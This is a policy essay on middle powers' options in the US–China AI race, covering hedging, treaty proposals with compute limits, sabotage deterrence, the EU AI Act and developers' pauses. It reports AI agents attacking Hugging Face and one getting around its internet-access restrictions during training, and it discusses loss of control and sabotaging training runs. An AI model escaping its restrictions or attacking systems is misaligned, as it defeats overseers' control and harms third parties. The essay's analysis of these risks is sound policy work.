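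Unlike a promise, a kill switch would not depend on American goodwill, and a country that had already lost access would have less to lose by using it. But using it would be an attack on a nuclear power, and it might destroy only the computers, because someone could have stored a copy of the AI's parameters elsewhere. Washington would probably accept a kill switch only while it badly needed the allies' chips, and would try to disable it as soon as it no longer did. The commitment problem would then return, and it would be more dangerous because both sides would be tempted to act first.

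### The second stage: AI that refuses to subjugate other states

The second stage is a backup in case the United States is heading for total dominance anyway. Middle powers would first demand a pause in AI development. They would also demand that developers build superintelligence to refuse to help anyone attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Even with these protections, the United States could become far richer than everyone else. Forethought adds that developers could train the AI to keep giving these countries equal access, which might protect their prosperity as well as their independence.

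In the optimistic case, Washington would lose little by giving up the option of controlling other countries, since controlling them is probably not an important American goal. It would gain their cooperation and remove their reasons to attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

Davidson himself doubts the refusal could be made binding. For that, the US government would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one, change the law or bomb the data centres it runs on. That would amount to permanently handing military and political power to AI, which he accepts might seem insane to Americans. A reader replied that the handover would have to come soon enough to reassure the allies but late enough not to be reckless, and struggled to see how it could do both.

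Verification is just as hard. Inspectors could perhaps check how a developer trained the AI, but they would also have to show that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower the AI. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

Weaker safeguards may still be worth having. Davidson wants middle powers to act now, while they have the most leverage, by demanding to see the rules of behaviour for the powerful AI that the US government uses and arguing that military AI must obey international law. Washington could later remove such rules, but retraining and testing a model takes time and involves many people, some of whom might object or reveal the change. A safeguard that gave allies a few months' warning would be useful, unless Washington secretly kept a second model without it.

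### Hedging between suppliers and between powers

A government that trusts neither superpower can hedge. Brookings recommends keeping foreign partnerships while building enough capacity at home to choose between them, and rejects self-sufficiency as a goal. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible* calls a similar approach "managed interdependence". Under this approach, a government lists what it depends on at each layer, from minerals and energy to chips, networks and models. It then buys from a wider range of suppliers and adopts technical standards that make each one easier to replace.

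It has to do this for every important layer. A hospital that can switch between Claude and Mistral but runs both on an American cloud is protected against a dispute with Anthropic, though still exposed to an order from Washington.

A country can hedge between suppliers without hedging between superpowers. Chatham House cites Japan as an example of hedging because it combines Nvidia chips and American cloud services with SoftBank's networks and Japanese-language models, but the foreign suppliers in this example are American. Singapore comes closer to hedging between superpowers. Its national language model uses Alibaba's Qwen, and the country is considering joining China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, according to The Korea Times.

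Hedging costs money and needs skilled staff. Chatham House also warns that it can arouse suspicion on all sides, especially in defence. It adds that a country can become locked in to one supplier without noticing, as it gradually builds its data formats and staff training around a single system. Suppose hedging costs a country $1 billion a year, and that losing its main supplier would cost $20 billion without preparation but $5 billion with it. Hedging then pays if the chance of such a loss is more than about 7% a year, and after June 2026 few governments could be confident that the chance was lower.

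### Can a swing state gain influence?

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, makes a more ambitious case for hedging, based on South Korea, Singapore and India. Tran calls them "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with both technical ability and freedom to choose partners, and identifies three strategies:

- *Delay and hedging*: avoid early commitments while it is unclear whose technology and rules will prevail.
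- *Selective alignment*: side with different powers on different issues.
- *Normative intermediation*: help rival systems of rules to work together.

Nobody fully understands how large AI models produce their answers, and the United States and China cannot reliably verify each other's capabilities or commitments. The argument is that this makes audits, certificates and disclosure rules more important, and that a country whose institutions both sides trust could act as an intermediary.

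This is plausible for standards, where Singapore already has a good reputation for testing AI, but less convincing for security. A superpower could accept a Singaporean certificate for a medical chatbot without giving Singapore its best cyber model. The study's cases were also states that already had room to manoeuvre, which limits what it can show. South Korea has less freedom than the label suggests, because American troops help defend it. Tran also accepts that lasting non-alignment is harder now than in the Cold War, when the two blocs' economies were much more separate.

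Many Southeast Asian governments hedge because they do not expect to change the US-China rivalry. Lee (2026), in a memo for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes a common view in the region that even Japan, India, South Korea and Australia cannot significantly alter its course. Hass (2025), in *US-China AI Competition*, argues that being caught in the middle is uncomfortable but safer for Southeast Asia than being seen as one power's exclusive partner.

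### The Gulf states' record

The Gulf states are the best test of whether wealth allows a country to avoid siding with either power. The Atlantic Council (2026) compares their dealings with American AI companies and Chinese hardware suppliers to the non-alignment of Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister. Chatham House presents the United Arab Emirates as a model of alignment with the United States. Both descriptions are partly right, because the Emirates trade widely with China but have moved towards the United States in frontier AI.

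The Emirates made that move partly under pressure. American officials had worried that China might get access to advanced chips through G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company. In December 2023 the head of G42 said that the company could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. G42 then sold its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The Emirates had ample money but still had to choose, because only the United States could supply the chips they wanted.

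Gulf sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, including $12.9 billion from Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. The total is less than a fifth of what Leicht thinks an independent frontier developer would cost each year. The Atlantic Council article, whose author is a partner at an Abu Dhabi venture fund, is optimistic about the region but acknowledges that Gulf investors still have to buy chips and frontier models from the United States and China. The spending has won the Gulf states better terms, but they still depend on American licences.

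### When does a superpower force a choice?

Whether other countries can keep hedging depends mainly on what the superpowers want from AI. If both treat it as a weapon, Leicht expects them to share it only with countries they trust, and a middle power will have to pick a patron. If both treat it more like oil, they will want to sell as much as possible, and any country with a good source of income can buy from either.

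The choice is hardest if the United States restricts access to its best models while China sells or gives away slightly weaker ones. A middle power must then choose between paying heavily to stay near the frontier and settling for cheaper, less capable models. The cheaper option could prove disastrous if the restricted capabilities later became essential to its security.

Today's situation is closest to this mixture, although it varies by product. Washington wants to sell chips and ordinary commercial models but restricts the strongest cyber models. Pressure to choose will therefore probably come first in defence, intelligence, telecoms and the largest data centres. That pressure would grow if AI became more useful for war than for business, if the gap between the best models and freely available ones widened, or if advanced chips stayed scarce.

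Britain faced a similar choice over its mobile networks, and its attempt to hedge lasted less than six months because the United States acted against the supplier. In January 2020 Britain decided to let the Chinese company Huawei supply limited parts of its 5G network, despite American objections. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips, which made Huawei's future equipment harder for Britain to trust. In July Britain banned new purchases of the company's 5G equipment and ordered operators to remove what they had already installed by the end of 2027.

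Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) described an attempt by Washington and large American technology companies to force a similar choice in AI. The superpowers have since formed rival groups, the American-led Pax Silica for AI supply chains and China's World AI Cooperation Organization. But Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks in mid-2026, so joining one doesn't yet rule out joining the other.

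Kazakhstan has also signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia, while attracting record Chinese investment. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told The Korea Times that "everyone is hedging" but that her country's position is very precarious. Experts cited in the same article think countries may not be able to choose freely for much longer, although the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September could ease the pressure.

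### An ally, a non-aligned power and an investor

The right answer depends mostly on whom a country fears and who would help defend it.

| | Treaty ally, such as Japan or Poland | India | Gulf investor, such as the Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main military worry | China or Russia | China and Pakistan | Iran |
| What it needs most | American defence, including nuclear protection | Chips, models and export markets | Chips, licences and protection |
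| Could it turn to Beijing? | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Partly, outside frontier AI |
| Best position | With Washington, on written terms and with a fallback | Leaning towards Washington, without exclusive commitments | American systems for frontier AI, trade with both |

A treaty ally of the United States has largely made its choice already. Japan could not turn to China for protection instead, because China is the country it needs protection from. It should use its value to Washington to get its terms of access to American AI in writing. Poland fears Russia more than China, so it has more room to do business with Beijing, but it would risk losing American help if its armed forces used Chinese systems. Both countries can run open-weight models on their own hardware without giving up their alliances with the United States.

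India has better reasons to avoid committing fully. It has no formal ally that would fight for it, and it buys many of its weapons from Russia. In August 2025 Washington raised tariffs on most Indian goods to 50%, half of that as a penalty for buying Russian oil, though it later lowered them. But India can't stay equally close to both superpowers, because Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash in 2020. It can lean towards Washington, as it did by signing the San Francisco Declaration in November, while developing its own models and working with France and Japan. If Washington restricted frontier AI to treaty allies, India's independence would put it at a serious disadvantage.

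The Emirates can keep trading with China in most goods but should treat frontier AI as an exception. Their data centres depend on American chips, and their defence against Iran depends heavily on the United States. They could reduce their risks by spreading their investments over several American developers, supporting open-weight models such as their own Falcon, and keeping some data centres outside the range of Iranian drones. Chinese hardware would be a poor substitute for American chips in the largest systems, and if the Emirates bought it, they could lose their licences for the American chips.

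## Can middle powers restrain the race itself?

No patron can protect a middle power from a war between the superpowers or from an AI that escapes human control. Every middle power therefore has an interest in slowing the race, whichever superpower it sides with. Middle powers could form a coalition large enough to bring the most ambitious treaty proposal into force, but they could hardly exert enough pressure to stop a superpower that expected to win. They have more influence over how developers test their models, and over whether Washington and Beijing could check each other's compliance if the two ever agreed to stop.

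### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

Amadori and his co-authors propose a binding agreement that would forbid the development of superintelligence and use trade to pressure countries that stayed out. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. They would also decide in advance which kinds of AI research cross a red line and how to respond to each breach. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence, on the grounds that the research was an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. All members would act together to spread the effects of any retaliation among themselves.

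The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, a government would give up little by signing. The table compares some coalitions without the United States and China with these thresholds, using the International Monetary Fund's GDP projections for 2026 at market exchange rates and United Nations population estimates.

| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Passes both? |
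|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| India, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Brazil | 18% | 24% | No |
| The six in the second row, with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |

The European Union and India would be enough by themselves. A coalition without India is possible but much harder to assemble. The six rich members would need about 900 million more people, and Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria, the three most populous countries left, have only about 790 million between them, so at least four countries would have to join the six. Mexico and the Philippines together could replace Pakistan if it refused because of its close ties to China.

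Passing the thresholds would not give a coalition much power over AI. Chip supply would be the strongest means of pressure for the EU and India, but they would control Dutch lithography machines and not South Korean memory or Taiwanese processors. They would also have to restrict American AI services from the first day, which would hurt Indian software companies long before it hurt OpenAI. EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 governments, and Washington could offer any one of them an exemption in return for a veto. The coalition could punish members that defected, but heavy penalties for leaving would also discourage governments from joining.

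The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for the trade rules, but both had American support from the start. The 1997 treaty against landmines is a closer parallel, since Canada and other middle powers pushed it through without the United States, Russia or China. It greatly reduced the trade in mines, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. The United States may also act against an institution that others built without it, as it did when it imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court. The European Council's *Canada and the European Union Building Together an Alliance for the Future* (2026) says the two partners "deeply regret" those sanctions.

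The self-defence clause is the weakest part of the proposal. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and states disagree about whether that covers an attack that has not yet begun. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the bombing. A training run is even further from an armed attack than a reactor is. Middle powers cannot change the Charter's rule for countries that haven't signed their treaty, and a superpower could use the same reasoning to justify an attack on a middle power's own frontier project.

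### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with the superpowers instead. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's executive council, which could later admit others.

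By one estimate, an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint American and Chinese pause would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. An agreement to pause therefore has to cover middle powers too, mainly to keep forbidden AI work from moving there.

The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model:

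- Below 10^22 operations, they need no permission.
- From 10^22 to 10^24, they need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Above 10^24, the agreement forbids the training run.

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. If each of the 4,000 chips that trained Mistral's Large 4 did 10^15 useful operations a second, two months of training used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the limit. The agreement would stop Europe's best developer as well as America's.

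To verify the agreement, governments would first locate existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers, then track new chips from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inside, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking.

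An undeclared cluster of 16 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper limit in about two years. One such cluster poses little danger. A hundred of them working together could in principle reach the upper limit in a week, although slow connections between them would make this difficult.

Better software is harder to control than chips, because inspectors can count the chips in a building but a useful idea may exist only in a few people's heads. If efficiency triples every year, a training run at the upper limit would in two years produce a model as good as one that takes nine times as many operations today. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. To enforce the ban, inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers.

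Middle powers would matter more to this agreement than the makeup of its council suggests. Inspectors can track new chips only with the help of the countries where companies make the chips and the machines used to produce them, chiefly Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. These governments could ask for seats on the council in return, and the draft suggests that states with specific leverage over AI may get them. A seat would matter because, according to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, if other methods fail. Without a seat, a middle power would have no say in a decision to attack a data centre on its own soil.

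Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. They also accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and that inspections might expose secrets.

### When a halt serves a state's own interest

Sceptics of both treaties usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which, whatever the other side does, each side does better by racing, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Neither side can then rely on the other's promise to stop unless someone can enforce it.

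Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that the game changes if states fear losing control of AI enough. A simplified version of their model has two equally capable states. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs both sides *C*. Each state that races adds an independent 15% risk of catastrophe, the figure the paper derives from surveys of experts. A state that races alone wins if it avoids catastrophe. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning. A state can then expect these results:

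| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| **It races** | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.36 − 0.28*C* |

The outcome depends on *C*. At *C* = 1, catastrophe is as much worse than losing as winning is better.

- If *C* is below about 2.3, racing is always the better choice, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If *C* is between about 2.3 and 2.8, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Trust and verification then decide what happens.
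- If *C* is above about 2.8, each state should pause even if the other races.

A smaller advantage from winning has a similar effect. If losing safely is worth 0.5 instead of 0, a state should match its rival's pause once *C* exceeds about 0.7. The full model also allows one state to be ahead of the other. This can produce a fourth outcome, in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe while the other state races because this is its only chance to catch up. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive.

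Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is growing, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But their model depends on the fears of decision-makers, and a poll of voters is only indirect evidence of those. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

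By the same numbers, a middle-power coalition would need severe penalties to deter a superpower from racing. At *C* = 1, racing against a rival that has paused is worth 0.70 and pausing is worth 0.50, so the penalty would have to exceed a fifth of the value of winning. If American leaders valued victory at $50 trillion, that would be more than $10 trillion, or about three times annual US exports. Amadori and his co-authors warn that even complete economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach, which is why they want governments to sign early.

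Middle powers might do better by reducing what the winner gains or by increasing trust. Coming second is less dangerous if AI cannot expose a country's nuclear forces, or if AI spreads quickly to other countries. Trust may depend on correcting mistaken beliefs about whether a rival is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke it into racing. But the paper also notes that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and neither side will find it easy to prove that it has stopped.

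### The threat of sabotage

If states cannot agree to stop, they could try to deter each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a counterpart to nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sought dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded, for example by secretly corrupting a training run or bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

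Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when the evidence is still ambiguous, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack everyone can see. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not go ahead, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

A middle power would find it very hard to make such a threat credible. It would first have to know that a decisive project was under way inside an American or Chinese company. Australia did not notice an AI agent in one of its government websites until the agent's developer told it. Britain's intelligence services are far more capable, but they rely heavily on American ones, which would be little help against an American project.

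The attack would also have to do lasting damage. If the leader's compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year, destroying 30% of it would set the leader back by less than five months. The best-known precedent, the Stuxnet computer worm, destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 but only delayed the programme. Dutch intelligence reportedly helped to get the worm into the plant. This shows that a middle power can help the United States carry out sabotage, which is very different from sabotaging the United States.

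Retaliation is the greatest obstacle. Most middle powers would be attacking either the country that defends them or a nuclear power that could do them far more harm in return. France has its own nuclear weapons, but a threat to risk nuclear war over a data centre in Texas would not be credible.

Middle powers are more likely to get caught up in sabotage between the superpowers. An American frontier cluster in Norway or the Emirates would be a natural target for China, and striking it might look less dangerous to Beijing than striking the United States. The advice to build far from cities could make thinly populated countries more attractive as hosts. But this danger may shrink, because Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he means it,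 allies would also lose the chance to trade data centres for access to AI.

### Laws and tests that already exist

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of any middle power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must test them for dangerous behaviour, guard them against theft and report serious incidents.

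These powers apply more to AI products than to the race itself, because the Act covers models that companies put on the European market. It exempts military and national security uses, and it largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally. An AI system that speeds up research inside Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore remain outside the law until the company sold it or a successor.

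Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For a developer with revenue of $60 billion, that would be $1.8 billion, about what Anthropic pays xAI for six weeks' use of one cluster. Exclusion from the European market would hurt more, but a developer can also choose to stay out. Meta withheld some models from European customers in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. Strict enforcement could leave Europeans with older models while the race continued elsewhere. Moderate enforcement is more promising, because a company that has to test a model for Europe may find it simplest to run the same tests before releasing it anywhere.

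Britain has expertise but little legal power. The AI Security Institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. Its loss of early access this autumn showed how much it depends on American consent.

Chatham House argued in October 2026 that Britain should take on a coordinating role. Britain has some standing for this, since the United States and China both signed the declaration at its Bletchley Park summit on AI safety in 2023. An obvious first step would be to pair British testers with the EU's legal powers. The AI Act already lets the European Commission appoint outside experts, and developers cannot lawfully ignore the Commission's requests as they can Britain's. Britain and the EU would still learn about most models only shortly before release, but they could agree on what counts as a dangerous result and respond together.

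### The developers' own pauses

AI developers have done more to slow AI development this year than any middle power has. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then stopped most work in which its most capable models used software tools and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

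On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that calls for AI companies to admit outside evaluators, for developers to coordinate on the speed of progress, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would admit them too.

None of this has stopped the race for long. By late autumn Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, and Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra. If capability doubles every four months, even a complete two-week halt leaves a developer's capability only about 8% below where it would have been. The companies paused to repair particular safeguards, and each could decide for itself when to resume. A lasting slowdown would need an agreement among competitors, which competition law may forbid unless governments permit it.

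The White House accord, which six companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. A company could meet all its terms and still build superintelligence as fast as possible. Foreign governments are not parties to the accord, but they could ask to see the auditors' findings as a condition of buying the models.

### What came of the US–China dialogue?

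The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They differ mainly in wording, with Washington using "super intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI". By 11 November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing the dialogue as established. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he also expects the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release.

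Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Trump wanted a narrower agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed any global regulation that could constrain AI. In Washington the next day, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", without explaining what they would be.

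The most specific result is an understanding between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should start without a person involved, as the US Treasury secretary describes it in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the agreement of November 2024, in which President Biden and Xi said that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. They would also have to settle what counts as a major operation, and whether a commander who approves hundreds of AI-selected targets a day counts as involved.

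The incident channel is more practical. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Middle powers would gain if the channel stopped an accident from turning into a war, but they are not part of it. If an American agent broke into a Chinese ministry, Washington might call Beijing, but Canberra would still depend on an email from the company. Australia and other middle powers could ask Washington for the same warnings, and the United States would lose very little by granting them.

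Nothing in these talks limits how fast either country develops AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened restrictions on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, suggested that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

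### The Canada–EU summit

Some Canadians hoped that middle powers would set out an alternative at the Canada–EU summit in Montreal on 30 October. A group of foreign policy experts had called for a Middle Power Charter, modelled on the Atlantic Charter of 1941. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, wanted it to include rules for AI. He accepted that middle powers "obviously cannot force American or Chinese laboratories to stop", but thought they could agree on principles, apply them to their own companies, inspect the most powerful systems and use their combined influence to seek a wider agreement.

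The summit instead produced an "Alliance for the Future", concerned mainly with trade, raw materials, energy and defence. Its AI measures are meant to build capacity. Anews' *EU, Canada launch new alliance for future with deals on defense* (2026) lists cooperation on cloud services, computing power, data and AI models. The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* reports that Canada will also join the EU's shared supercomputing programme. These steps could make both partners less dependent on American suppliers, but none would slow an American or Chinese developer.

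Canada and the EU together have about 20% of world GDP, almost enough by that measure to bring the proposed treaty into force, but only 6% of the world's people. They also haven't settled how close their relationship should be. The president of the European Commission had suggested associate EU membership for Canada, but Anews reports that Germany led resistance to the wording and that the final statement left it out. The leaders now plan to define an "ever-closer association" by their next summit, in 2027.
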